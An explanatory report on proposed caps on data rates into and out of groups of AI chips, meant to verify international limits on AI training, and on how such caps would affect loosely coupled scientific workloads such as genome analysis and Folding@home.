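# Loosely coupled computing under limits on chip interconnect

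## What would an interconnect cap limit, and how low might it be set?

Loosely coupled computing is large-scale computing whose parts exchange small amounts of data infrequently while they run. A laboratory that compares thousands of genomes with a reference can give each genome to a different machine, and the machines need nothing from each other until the end. Film rendering, drug screening and many kinds of simulation can be divided in the same way. Weather forecasting, by contrast, is tightly coupled. The air over one region affects the air over the next, so the machines that simulate neighbouring regions must keep exchanging results.

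An interconnect cap is a proposed limit on the rate at which data may pass into or out of a group of AI chips. The proposal comes from research on how governments could verify that others are keeping an agreement about AI. At the right level, a cap would let the chips keep answering users' requests with existing AI models but make it impractical to combine the chips to train a large new model. So far, such caps exist as designs and small prototypes. The chips also do other work, some of it loosely coupled, and whether a cap would hinder that work depends on what the cap restricts and how many bytes per second it allows.

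### Why training needs fast links and serving does not

An accelerator is a chip built to do a very large amount of arithmetic in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, such as Nvidia's A100 and its successor the H100. A node is one server, usually with several accelerators inside. A pod is a group of accelerators joined by very fast links, with only slower links to anything outside the group; it may be a single node, a full rack or several racks. Interconnect is the general word for all of these links. Their speeds differ a great deal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put the links inside a well-equipped A100 server at about 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), while the Ethernet cable between their own two test servers could carry 100 gigabits, or 12.5 GB, per second. (Network engineers count in bits, eight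 to the byte. The figures below are in bytes.)

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text and computes a correction, called a gradient, for every parameter. A single pod would take far too long to train the model, so developers put a copy on each of many pods and give each copy a different share of the batch. To keep the copies identical, the pods pool their gradients at the end of each step and each pod receives the average. The gradients are about as large as the model itself, and the pods have to exchange them at every step, every few seconds.

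*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes per gradient for 405 billion parameters, each pod sends roughly 810 GB per step and receives as much again. A step takes an estimated 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs about 131 GB/s in each direction throughout training.

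Answering users' questions, called inference, takes far less bandwidth into and out of a pod than training, because each pod holds a complete copy of the model and can work alone. Only text crosses the pod's boundary, in the form of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart scaled this up to 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes (KB), per second for a pod of 128 GPUs. Writing answers is slower than reading questions and would take about 17 KB/s. On these numbers, training needs some 1.5 million times the bandwidth of inference. The scaling from 16 GPUs to 128 is a guess, which Scher and Thiergart call a major source of error, but even if the result were a hundredfold too low, training would still need about 15,000 times the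 bandwidth.

Measurements on a small amount of real hardware are consistent with this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran training and inference on two nodes with two A100s each, and traffic between the nodes averaged about 1 GB/s for training and about 10 KB/s for inference.

### From the fixed set to the monitored pod

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed exploiting this gap with a "fixed set", a small number of accelerators that are tightly connected to each other but hard to connect to any others. The restriction would be built into the hardware. The idea has since entered policy proposals. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets among the ways to enforce limits on their use abroad.

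Scher and Thiergart proposed restricting the data center instead of the product. The data center would arrange the chips it already owns into pods and connect each pod to the outside through special network equipment, with a physical switch that allows either normal speed or a very low one. Inspectors and security cameras would check the position of the switch, so they would not need to see the operator's code, data or models, which is a large part of the appeal. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone could still carry enough data for some forms of training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could also turn the switches back to normal speed.

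Regulators had already tried an interconnect threshold for a different purpose. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which created a new category of advanced chips that American firms could not sell to China without a license. The Bureau would normally refuse these licenses. One criterion for the category was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest, gives the threshold as 600 GB/s, summed over all inputs and outputs except the connections to the chip's working memory. A lower tier, with much lighter controls, began at 150 GB/s.

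A year later the Bureau rewrote the category. The National Law Review reports that the new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, and the thresholds Mondaq lists concern only processing performance and "performance density", which is roughly performance per unit of chip area. However, in a reply to one commenter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that it retains the transfer-rate parameter. According to Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau made the change to catch chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

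That experience carries over to caps only in part. The export rule limited a single chip's peak rate, and a chip just under 600 GB/s is nearly as good for training as one just over. A cap leaves links inside the pod unrestricted and limits traffic across the pod's boundary to a rate many thousands of times lower, so setting the number slightly wrong would matter much less.

### Three published levels

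Developers who face slow links can train in ways that use them less, so Scher and Thiergart adjusted for this instead of simply picking a value between 85 KB/s and 131 GB/s. The best-known method is DiLoCo, in which each pod trains alone for many steps before pooling its changes with the others. Scher and Thiergart assumed that pods could pool a hundred times less often and compress what they send a hundredfold. A pod would then move about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second. Both factors have some support, but the experiments on infrequent pooling that were closest to standard training used models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The compression result came from fine-tuning, the light retraining of a finished model. It is uncertain whether the savings multiply at full scale, and Scher and Thiergart call their adjustment rough.

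They chose a cap of 125 KB/s (one megabit per second) in each direction to make even this low-bandwidth kind of training about a hundred times slower. The cap is about one and a half times their figure for inference.

The paper also considers pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. With 128 pods and a model shaped to suit this method, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second. If the cheater could compress the data a hundredfold, the rate would be 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama. As the paper notes, these limits are illustrative.

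Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between nodes, which separated training from inference in their four-GPU experiment. This is not quite independent evidence, because Scher supervised the project. Training two small language models across the two nodes produced 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic between them. Text inference stayed far below 1 MB/s. Generating images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at one request every two seconds, produced peaks of about 700 KB/s, and short videos produced less traffic than images because each one takes so long to compute.

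They also tried DiLoCo, with the nodes synchronizing every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes (TB) to about 100 GB, sent in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s that their monitoring software would easily flag. The cap looks weaker as a hard limit. At 1 MB/s, sending 100 GB would take a little over a day, while the ordinary run needed less than an hour and a half to send 10 TB at 2 GB/s. By that arithmetic the slowdown is about twentyfold, well short of the hundredfold that Scher and Thiergart aimed for, though a test with two nodes and an eight-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about a large run.

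The 1 MB/s cap may also be too low for larger nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who propose it, estimate that a modern node of 72 GPUs, each handling up to 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 MB/s for inference. They expect the parties to negotiate a higher threshold where an operator can show a need for it, so 1 MB/s is best treated as a starting point suited to small nodes.

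Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, proposes by far the loosest limit. Its design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, treats a rack of 72 GPUs serving a model of about six trillion parameters as the pod. The rack could read at most about 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, tripled to allow for encryption and formatting, text would take 5 or 6 MB/s, and a load heavy with images could reach 30 to 60 MB/s. The brief roughly doubles the highest figure and recommends a cap of 125 MB/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds.

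If such a generous cap works, it is because the brief aims only to stop the training of models ten times larger than the biggest current ones. The working data for training such a model would fill the fast memory of 36 to 71 pods, so no pod could hold a copy, and the constant traffic within a single copy would have to cross the capped boundary between pods. A router adds to the difficulty by sending every incoming request to a pod chosen at random, which makes it hard for one pod to reach another particular pod. The brief estimates that with both measures in place, training would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. If an operator could arrange the pods to defeat the random routing, the cap alone would multiply GPU-hours by perhaps 90 to 220, and by as little as 25 with compression.

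This is the weakest evidence of the three. An AI research tool generated the appendix that contains these calculations, the company has an interest in the product, and nobody had built or attacked the design when the brief appeared. The brief concedes that training within one pod is outside its scope, but says the cap and router would prevent efficient training of smaller models across many pods. But Scher and Thiergart's low-bandwidth method for training a Llama-sized model needs only 13.1 MB/s per pod, about a tenth of Lucid's cap. The router might not help much either, since every pod in such a scheme needs the same averaged update and it hardly matters which one receives it first.

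| Proposal | Group behind the cap | Cap | Per accelerator | Most data in a day | What counts towards it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Pod of 128 H100s | 125 KB/s each way | about 1 KB/s | 10.8 GB each way | All traffic in or out of the pod, outside scheduled high-speed periods | Calculation from Meta's published figures |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Node of 2 A100s | 1 MB/s between nodes | 500 KB/s | 86 GB | All traffic on the node's network connection | Experiment with four GPUs |
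| Lucid Computing | Rack of 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s each way, averaged over a minute | about 1.7 MB/s | 10.8 TB each way | All traffic in or out of the pod, which must all be inference requests and answers | Machine-generated calculation by a vendor |

The per-accelerator and daily figures are calculated from the published caps. In the middle row, the 1 MB/s limit works out to 500 KB/s per accelerator only because the test nodes were so small; on a rack of 72 accelerators, the same limit would leave 14 KB/s each. The prototype also raises an alarm when traffic exceeds 2 GB in an hour. A job running steadily at 1 MB/s would move 3.6 GB in that time and trigger the alarm, so an operator could sustain only about 0.56 MB/s, or 48 GB a day.

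The allowance per accelerator grows about 1,800-fold from the strictest cap to the loosest, and much of that difference comes from faster inference. Scher and Thiergart's figure amounts to about 300 tokens per second for each GPU, compared with more than 6,000 for Lucid's. Lucid also allows about six times as many bytes per token and includes capacity for images. If a pod of 128 GPUs handled 10,000 tokens per second on each, it would need around 2.6 MB/s for plain text, some twenty times the 125 KB/s limit. A cap that strict would now probably slow the inference it was meant to spare, unless operators compressed the text heavily. Scher and Thiergart think compression to less than one bit per token is likely, which would close most of that gap. An agreement would have to revise its cap repeatedly, because the lower end of the range may rise as chips improve, while better methods of low-communication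 training may be a reason to lower it.

### Everything that crosses the boundary

All three designs limit the quantity of data, whatever its purpose, so a byte of gradients from a forbidden training run counts the same as a byte of results from a permitted genome analysis. For loosely coupled work, it is therefore necessary to distinguish two kinds of traffic. Coupling traffic is what the parts of a computation send each other while they run, and loosely coupled work has almost none. Staging traffic is the input a task needs before it can start and the output collected afterwards. A task that is entirely independent of its neighbours may still read hundreds of gigabytes from a disk outside the pod.

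A pod used for inference must load the model before it can answer anything, and under a cap of 125 KB/s, loading Llama 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a cap, applied naively, would make the chips unusable, and they would periodically allow the pod high-speed traffic, for instance once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model broke their limit, and they suggest exceptions for rare bursts. Both proposals were designed for loading model files.

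This literature hardly covers other users of the chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a well-set limit would probably do little harm to text inference and smaller training runs, and they worry about images and video, but they give no estimate for scientific or industrial computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they did not test uses of accelerators outside AI, such as weather simulation. Weather simulation is tightly coupled, so the harm is easy to predict once it spreads over several pods. The effect on loosely coupled work is harder to predict, and their experiment provides no evidence about it.

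Lucid's cap is the most generous of the three, but its design requires each pod to become what the brief calls a "pure inference appliance", with no way in or out except requests to a model and the model's answers. Even a web search for the model has to run on a machine outside the pod. The brief lists direct access to data stores and custom research code among the things this rule would disrupt most, and both are ordinary in scientific computing. An operator who adopted the design would have to run genome or seismic work on accelerators outside the pods, however little data it needed.

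## How can you tell whether a cap would slow a given workload?

A cap slows a workload when data cannot cross the pod's boundary as fast as the chips inside use it. To tell whether this will happen, you can estimate how many bytes must cross for each hour of computing. The usual terms in parallel computing cover only part of this traffic, because they describe how much data the pieces of a job exchange with each other but not how much they read from and write to storage.

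### How the pieces of a job depend on each other

A job is embarrassingly parallel if it can be split into tasks that each run on their own once they have their input. In the training slides *Introduction to High Throughput Computing*, Koch (2025) gives the example of a student whose model predicts how well a medical trial design will perform. One run takes about four hours, and the student wants to try 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations of settings. One computer would need 32 days, while 192 computers could finish in four hours.

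Other loosely coupled jobs exchange a little data as they run. Suppose a company looks for the cheapest set of delivery routes by starting a search from a different point on each of a hundred computers. Every ten minutes, each computer sends the others its best routes so far, and the searches that have fallen behind restart from a better set. The messages are small, and a late one has little effect on the search. Embarrassingly parallel work is the extreme case, in which the computers exchange no messages.

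Tightly coupled jobs, such as forecasting weather or simulating a crack spreading through metal, exchange data many times a second. The crack simulation does so because what happens in each region depends at every instant on the regions beside it.

High-throughput computing means running very many independent tasks and judging performance by how many finish in a week or a month. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's course page *High Throughput Computing* (2025) describes two common forms: parameter sweeps, which repeat one calculation with different input values, and pipelines, which apply the same operations to many files. Another of Koch's examples is a plant pathology laboratory with 50 genome samples that all need the same first step of analysis. The laboratory cares about when all 50 are done and hardly at all about how fast any one runs.

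### Coupling traffic and staging traffic

All of these terms describe coupling traffic, which varies independently of staging traffic, each task's input and output. In *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, worked out which jobs were worth sending to distant computers over the internet, and his examples illustrate this well. The prices are long out of date, but the contrasts still hold.

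SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, had almost no traffic of either kind. Each computer worked for 12 hours on half a megabyte. BLAST, a program that compares a DNA sequence with a large database of known ones, also splits into independent searches, but the databases were then about 50 GB and most searches took only a few minutes of processor time. A computer without its own copy would have spent far longer fetching the database than searching it. A crack simulation had very little staging traffic for the amount of work, reading 100 MB and writing 10 GB over more than seven years of processor time, but its processors exchanged so much data with each other that it needed a tightly connected cluster.

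### The test

Suppose a pod runs n tasks at once. Each task moves D bytes across the boundary, counted in whichever direction is busier, and computes for T seconds once its data are at hand. To keep its chips fully busy, the pod then needs a bandwidth of

B = nD/T.

For the crack simulation, D would be the 10 GB of output, not the 100 MB of input. If a cap counts both directions together, D is the sum of input and output.

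Now impose a cap of β bytes per second. The chips can finish n/T tasks per second, and the boundary can supply data for β/D tasks per second. The pod works at the lower of these two rates. Dividing by the full rate, n/T, gives the fraction of full speed at which the pod runs:

min(1, β/B).

A pod that needs no more than the cap allows runs at full speed. One that needs ten times as much as the cap allows runs at a tenth of full speed.

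Engineers have long used the same reasoning inside a single computer, where they call it the roofline model. *The Configuration Wall* (Van Delm, Crols and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version, in which the attainable speed is either the processor's peak speed or the memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program performs per byte, whichever is lower. *Ridgeline* (2022) adds a second limit of the same form for network links, which the standard model leaves out.

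The formula assumes that transfers overlap with computing, so that the data for the next task arrive while the current one is still running. The pod therefore needs room to store them. If the chips sit idle during each transfer, every round takes T + nD/β seconds and the speed falls to 1/(1 + B/β) of full speed. Van Delm and colleagues describe the same loss on a smaller scale: a chip that can process 100 items per cycle, but needs three cycles of setup before each one-cycle burst of work, averages only 25 items per cycle. For staging traffic, failing to overlap at most halves the speed. The loss is greatest when the need equals the cap, where the speed drops from 100% to 50%, and is about 9% when the need is a tenth of the cap.

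Coupling traffic rarely overlaps with computing, because the data one task needs from another do not exist until the other has produced them. Input for a single job with nothing queued behind it rarely does either, because the job cannot start until its input arrives. The second formula is therefore safer for both.

Gray used a simpler rule, based on computation per byte. He concluded that sending data to a distant computer was worthwhile only at around 100,000 instructions per byte, or a processor-day per gigabyte. For a 2003 processor, that was about 12 KB/s. The ratio of instructions to bytes is a property of the program, but the bandwidth it needs also depends on the speed of the chip. At 100,000 operations per byte, a GPU sustaining 10 trillion operations per second would need 100 MB/s, most of what Lucid Computing's cap allows a whole rack. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, 128 such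 GPUs would share 125 KB/s, so a program would have to perform about ten billion operations per byte. Running an old program 50 times faster on a new chip also multiplies its bandwidth need by 50. A workload's reputation for needing little data may therefore be out of date, and the value of T should come from the chips that the cap would cover.

### Two invented tasks under the three caps

The first task runs on one GPU for four hours and moves 50 MB, so it needs about 3.5 KB/s. The second runs on one node and needs 60 GB of input. For the first task, the table assumes that every GPU in the capped group is running a copy. For the second, it assumes that the task runs for a day while the rest of the group is idle.

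| Cap | What shares it | 50 MB task: need of the whole group | 50 MB task: speed | 60 GB task: time to transfer | 60 GB task: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 125 KB/s | Pod of 128 GPUs | 444 KB/s | 28% | 5.6 days | 18% |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 MB/s | Node of 2 GPUs | 7 KB/s | 100% | 17 hours | 100% |
| Lucid Computing, 125 MB/s | Rack of 72 GPUs | 250 KB/s | 100% | 8 minutes | 100% |

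The speeds come from the formula with overlapping transfers. The last row reflects only Lucid's numerical limit, not the inference-only rule that comes with it, which would keep both tasks out of the pod.

Running alone in the 128-GPU pod, the first task would use under 3% of the strictest cap. With all 128 GPUs running such tasks, each GPU's share of the cap is a little under 1 KB/s, and the pod takes more than three and a half times as long as it would without the cap. For the tasks to fit under the cap, each GPU would have to compute for about 14 hours on its 50 MB.

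Which group shares the cap matters even more for the second task. A pod of 128 GPUs might have 16 nodes of eight GPUs each. If each node had to fetch its own 60 GB a day, the pod would need 11 MB/s and run at about 1% of full speed, so a day's computing would take about three months. A rack of 18 such nodes would need 12.5 MB/s, a tenth of Lucid's cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit applies to each node separately, so adding nodes does not reduce how much each can transfer. However, a node fetching 60 GB a day moves 2.5 GB an hour, which would set off their prototype's hourly alarm at 2 GB.

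In a steady stream of tasks like the one in the middle row, the 17-hour transfers can run while other tasks are computing and add no time. A researcher with only one such task would wait 17 hours for the data and then 24 for the computing, about 41 hours instead of 24.

### Where quick estimates go wrong

The most common error is to assume that a parallel workload needs no network. OSG, a US consortium, pools computers from more than a hundred institutions to run independent tasks. Its guide, *Computation on the Open Science Pool*, describes the ideal job as one that uses a single processor core, finishes within ten hours and reads less than 500 MB. A job at both the time and data limits needs about 14 KB/s. These jobs use no GPU, but if each chip in a 128-GPU pod needed data at that rate, the pod would need 1.8 MB/s and run at 7% of full speed under the strictest cap. A 72-GPU node with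 the same need per chip would be exactly at the limit under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s cap. OSG also accepts jobs that read up to 10 GB and run for up to 20 hours, and a job at both of those limits needs ten times as much bandwidth.

A cap can also slow a workload whose average need is below it, if the transfers come in bursts. Suppose a 72-GPU node under the 1 MB/s cap runs the 50 MB task on every chip. Its average need over four hours is 250 KB/s, a quarter of the cap. But if all 72 tasks start at the same moment and none has fetched its input in advance, the node needs 3.6 GB at once, which takes an hour to arrive. At least some of the chips are idle during that hour, and a round lasts up to five hours instead of four. The burst would also trip the hourly alarm. If the operator staggers the tasks, each one waits about 50 seconds for its own 50 MB and the loss is negligible.

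Averaged measurements can hide this kind of burst. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor took readings every 15 seconds and averaged them over five minutes, so their training runs appeared on the graph as a flat line at about 2 GB/s. They explain that the true signal would be a series of spikes close to the full speed of the cable. To check whether a job would fit under a cap, an operator needs to know the period over which the cap is averaged. Lucid's cap allows 7.5 GB each way in any minute, however unevenly the data flows, while a hard limit of 1 MB/s applies in every second.

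Estimates often include a task's scientific data but omit everything else it needs to start. Koch lists software and scripts alongside data, and researchers commonly send the software as a container, a single file that contains a program and all the other programs it depends on. If the 50 MB task arrives with a 5 GB container every time, D becomes a hundred times larger. A 128-GPU pod would then need 45 MB/s and run at about 0.3% of full speed under the strictest cap. Reference data can slow a job in the same way, as the BLAST databases did.

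The last mistake is to assume that only jobs that run well on volunteers' computers would run well in a capped pod, which makes caps look worse than they are. OSG's guidance treats jobs as a doubtful fit if they need more than one GPU or use MPI, the standard software for passing messages between processors. That is sensible for a pool of scattered machines with ordinary links between them, but eight GPUs inside a capped pod can still exchange many gigabytes a second.

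Whether a cap slows a workload can depend on the unit the cap applies to. Suppose a simulation needs eight GPUs that exchange 1 GB per second. If the cap applies to a 128-GPU pod or a 72-GPU rack, this traffic stays inside the unit, where the cap doesn't limit it. If the cap applies to two-GPU nodes, the simulation has to span four nodes and its traffic has to cross links limited to 1 MB/s, which would slow it about a thousandfold. Gray's crack simulation needed a cluster in 2003 and might well fit in one node today, but its 10 GB of output would still take 22 hours to leave a pod at 125 KB/s.

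### Changing the ratio

The formula depends on D/T, so an operator can make a workload fit under the cap by moving fewer bytes or doing more computing on each byte.

Larger tasks help when the extra computing uses the same data. Suppose a researcher plans 100 different one-hour analyses of the same 60 GB. Run as 100 separate tasks that each download the data, they each need 16.7 MB/s. One long task that downloads the data once and runs all 100 analyses needs 167 KB/s. Larger tasks don't help when each additional piece of work brings its own data. Two genomes take twice as long to analyse as one but are twice as large, so putting them in the same task leaves D/T unchanged. For the same reason, splitting a large dataset into small pieces, which OSG recommends for inputs of many terabytes, makes each task easier to schedule but does not reduce the total data that has to cross the boundary.

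Compression reduces D directly. The 50 MB task would fit under the strictest cap if its data shrank 3.6-fold, which is plausible for text but unlikely for files that are already compressed. In *Shifting Between Compute and Memory Bounds*, Naraparaju, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compressed the data passing between a computer's processor and memory, so that they could move a program from being limited by data transfer to being limited by arithmetic. Their result is about memory, but the same reasoning applies to networks as long as unpacking the data does not add much to T. For the 60 GB task, fourfold compression cuts the transfer at 125 KB/s from 5.6 days to 1.4.

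Keeping a local copy, or cache, helps most when many tasks share the same data. If each task needs u bytes of its own and k tasks share another s bytes, D falls from u + s to u + s/k. Suppose 55 of the 60 GB are a reference database shared by 100 tasks, and the other 5 GB are particular to each task. D is then 5.55 GB, and the transfer at 125 KB/s takes about 12 hours instead of 5.6 days. Caching also reduces the average traffic from the software container in the earlier example to almost nothing. Loading its 5 GB once takes 11 hours at 125 KB/s, but if the pod then uses it for a month, the average is about 2 KB/s.

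The first copy of that reference database would still take five days to reach the cache under the strictest cap, unless the operator loaded it during one of the high-speed periods that Scher and Thiergart propose. Storage inside the pod may also be limited. Lucid's brief describes a pod with 4 TB of fast storage and recommends that inspectors cap and check this amount, because extra storage would help an operator train a forbidden model. That is ample for software and a few reference databases. Caching doesn't help a job that reads hundreds of terabytes of data only once, since all of it has to cross the pod boundary anyway.

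## How much useful computing has been done over ordinary internet links?

For more than two decades, volunteers have let scientists use their idle home computers, which are connected only by ordinary internet links. These projects are the most direct evidence that a great deal of computing can be useful even when the machines exchange no data with each other. The largest, Folding@home, was arguably the fastest computer in the world in 2020.

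A home internet connection is slower than data-center links but much faster than the strictest proposed cap would allow. A connection that uploads 10 megabits per second gives a computer's single GPU 1.25 MB/s. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, each GPU in a full pod of 128 would get about 1 KB/s, over a thousand times less. So a project that runs well on volunteers' machines may still need more bandwidth than a strict cap allows.

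### Splitting up the folding problem

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists want to know how they fold and how they move afterwards. A simulation computes the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond) and cannot begin until the previous one ends. When the project began, a single processor simulated about one nanosecond per day, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009). At that speed, simulating ten microseconds of folding would have taken 27 years.

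Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford University realised that simple proteins did not need one long simulation. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) explain in *Folding@home* that a simple protein is nearly always either unfolded or folded, with one large energy barrier between the two. While it is unfolded, it is about as likely to cross the barrier in one nanosecond as in the next. A thousand ten-nanosecond simulations that exchange no data therefore have about the same chance of catching a crossing as one ten-microsecond simulation, and the folding rate can be calculated from the share that fold.

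The laboratory launched Folding@home in October 2000. Its servers send each volunteer's computer a "work unit", which contains a starting structure and instructions for a short stretch of simulation. The computer runs the simulation and returns the result, and the servers can use the final positions of the atoms to start the next unit. If a unit does not come back by its deadline, the servers send it to someone else. The computers contact the servers only at the beginning and end of a unit, and the time between ranges from tens of minutes to a few days (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*). In roughly its first year, the project gathered 10,000 years of processor time from more than 40,000 participants.

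### From short simulations to slow motions

The shortcut works less well when a protein has to pass through an intermediate shape. Each simulation must then cross two barriers in a row, and a short one rarely has time. Voelz and colleagues reproduce a 2001 formula by Shirts and Pande for the average wait until the first of many independent simulations finishes. If the two barriers are equally difficult, a hundred simulations get there only about 15 times sooner than one. Many of the proteins that Folding@home simulated in its early years had such intermediate shapes, some of which lasted far longer than a single simulation.

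Pande's group turned to Markov state models, on which it published its first papers in 2004. A Markov state model lists the shapes a protein can take and gives the probability that it moves from each one to each of the others within a fixed interval, called the lag time. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They run many short simulations from different starting shapes.
2. They take snapshots from all the simulations and group similar shapes into states. Zimmerman and colleagues used between 2,500 and 10,000 states per protein.
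3. For every pair of states i and j, they count how often a simulation that was in i was in j one lag time later. Call this count c(i, j).
4. They divide each count by the total for its starting state, which gives the probability T(i, j) = c(i, j) / Σₖ c(i, k). Zimmerman and colleagues first add a tiny amount to every count, so that no probability is exactly zero.
5. They calculate the long-run behavior from the table T. The populations π that satisfy πT = π are the shares of time the protein spends in each state. Each eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 corresponds to a motion that takes about −τ / ln λ, where τ is the lag time.

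As an invented example, suppose a protein folds in two stages, from unfolded to halfway and from halfway to folded, with no movement in the other direction. Researchers start 10,000 simulations of 100 nanoseconds from the unfolded shape, and 100 of them reach halfway. They start another 10,000 from halfway, and 100 of those fold. Each stage has a 1% chance per 100 nanoseconds, so it takes about ten microseconds on average, and the whole process about twenty. More likely than not, no single simulation shows the protein folding from start to finish. The simulations total two milliseconds, about as long as one continuous simulation would need to record a hundred complete foldings. The model lets 20,000 machines share the computing but does not reduce the total.

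The method has worked on a real protein of this difficulty, NTL9, a fragment of 39 amino acids that folds in about a millisecond. In a 2010 study, Voelz and other members of Pande's group sorted their snapshots into 100,000 clusters and merged these into 2,000 states. They used a lag time of 12 nanoseconds, about 80,000 times shorter than the folding time. The slowest motion in the model took about a millisecond, close to the time measured in experiments, although only a few of the simulations had recorded a complete folding.

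Researchers can also use the results of one batch of simulations to choose starting points for the next. Zimmerman and colleagues did this with the spike protein, which the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells. In each of 22 rounds, they ran 22 simulations of 40 nanoseconds, built a Markov state model, and picked the most promising shapes to start from next. Voelz and colleagues, who developed the method, put the cost of such simulations at about $70,000, against well over $3 million by conventional methods. The simulations within a round are independent, and only the choice of new starting points needs all their results, so the machines would exchange data once per round. Zimmerman's rounds ran on Microsoft's cloud, and the shapes they found became starting points for more than a millisecond of simulation on volunteers' computers.

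A Markov state model can't replace every long simulation. If no simulation crosses a particular barrier, the counts contain no evidence about how often the protein crosses it, and the tiny amount added in step 4 doesn't provide any. Grouping shapes into states also discards the protein's history, which distorts the rates unless the lag time is long enough for the history to stop mattering. Each simulation must last at least as long as the lag time. The researchers also never get a continuous record of one molecule. *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process* describes Anton, a special-purpose supercomputer that a private laboratory built to produce such records, and which reached a millisecond in a single simulation.

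Each short simulation is itself tightly coupled. A 40-nanosecond simulation takes ten million steps of four femtoseconds each, and at every step each atom's movement depends on its neighbours' current positions. Each simulation therefore has to run on one machine or one group of machines with fast links. Faster chips have made this much easier. According to *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing*, one simulation of a small virus that needed 256 supercomputer nodes in 2006 now runs equally fast on a single workstation GPU.

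### What a million volunteers produced

Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic and more than a million within three months. Zimmerman and colleagues estimate that its speed peaked at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, using 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak speed of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

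The figure comes from counting the devices that took part over three days and multiplying by an assumed speed for each. The assumed GPU speed is conservative, since it is lower than that of a card from 2014. But the method inflates the total by counting the operations an ordinary processor would need to do the same work, which is about twice what the GPUs actually perform. Without that adjustment, the same assumptions give about 0.53 exaFLOPS. The comparison with Summit also holds only for work that splits into independent pieces, since Summit could run tightly coupled programs that volunteers' computers could not.

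The computing produced 0.1 seconds of simulated time across more than two dozen proteins and complexes, whereas a typical dataset contains a few microseconds for one protein. The spike protein opened much wider in the simulations than in experimental snapshots, which explained how certain antibodies could bind to parts that seemed buried. The simulations also revealed more than 50 "cryptic pockets", hollows that are absent from the experimental structures and where a drug might bind.

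A pocket in a simulation is only a lead for drug designers, and most of these still needed laboratory tests. The project made a more practical contribution to the COVID Moonshot, an international effort to design a patent-free antiviral drug. Chemists usually run accurate calculations of binding strength on a few dozen molecules at a time. Volunteers' computers ran them on tens of thousands, which helped chemists decide which to make. Voelz and colleagues reported in 2023 that new compounds from this work were progressing towards clinical trials.

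Folding@home's 2020 peak came during a surge in response to an emergency, so it is a poor guide to the project's normal capacity. The project has continued since then. In April 2026, *RESEARCH*, a third-party statistics page, still listed the average output of different GPUs on Folding@home simulations.

### Computers that strangers can switch off

Most other volunteer projects use BOINC, free software that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. The SETI@home project moved to it in 2005. According to *SETI@home* (2025), the project's earlier software required every volunteer to install a new version whenever the scientists changed their analysis. A computer running BOINC downloads a program and its input files from a project's server, runs the job, uploads the output and requests more work.

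The scientists cannot trust the computers, which may be faulty or belong to someone who wants to cheat. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) describes the basic remedy, in which the server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree, or sends the job to a third if they don't. This at least halves the useful computing. BOINC therefore also records how many correct results in a row each computer has returned, and checks reliable computers only occasionally. Anderson reports that this brings the overhead close to zero. An operator of a capped pod would own the chips and could mostly skip such checks.

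At the end of 2018, BOINC projects had about 700,000 active devices, with 560,000 GPUs, and an average throughput of 93 petaFLOPS, or 0.093 exaFLOPS. BOINC had twice as many GPUs as Folding@home at its peak but a tenth of the speed. If Anderson had multiplied the number of GPUs by Folding@home's assumed speed per GPU, he would have got about two exaFLOPS. A total based on the number of devices is a much better measure of potential than of the computing that scientists actually receive. BOINC remains in use, and World Community Grid, one of its projects, listed four research projects as active in May 2026.

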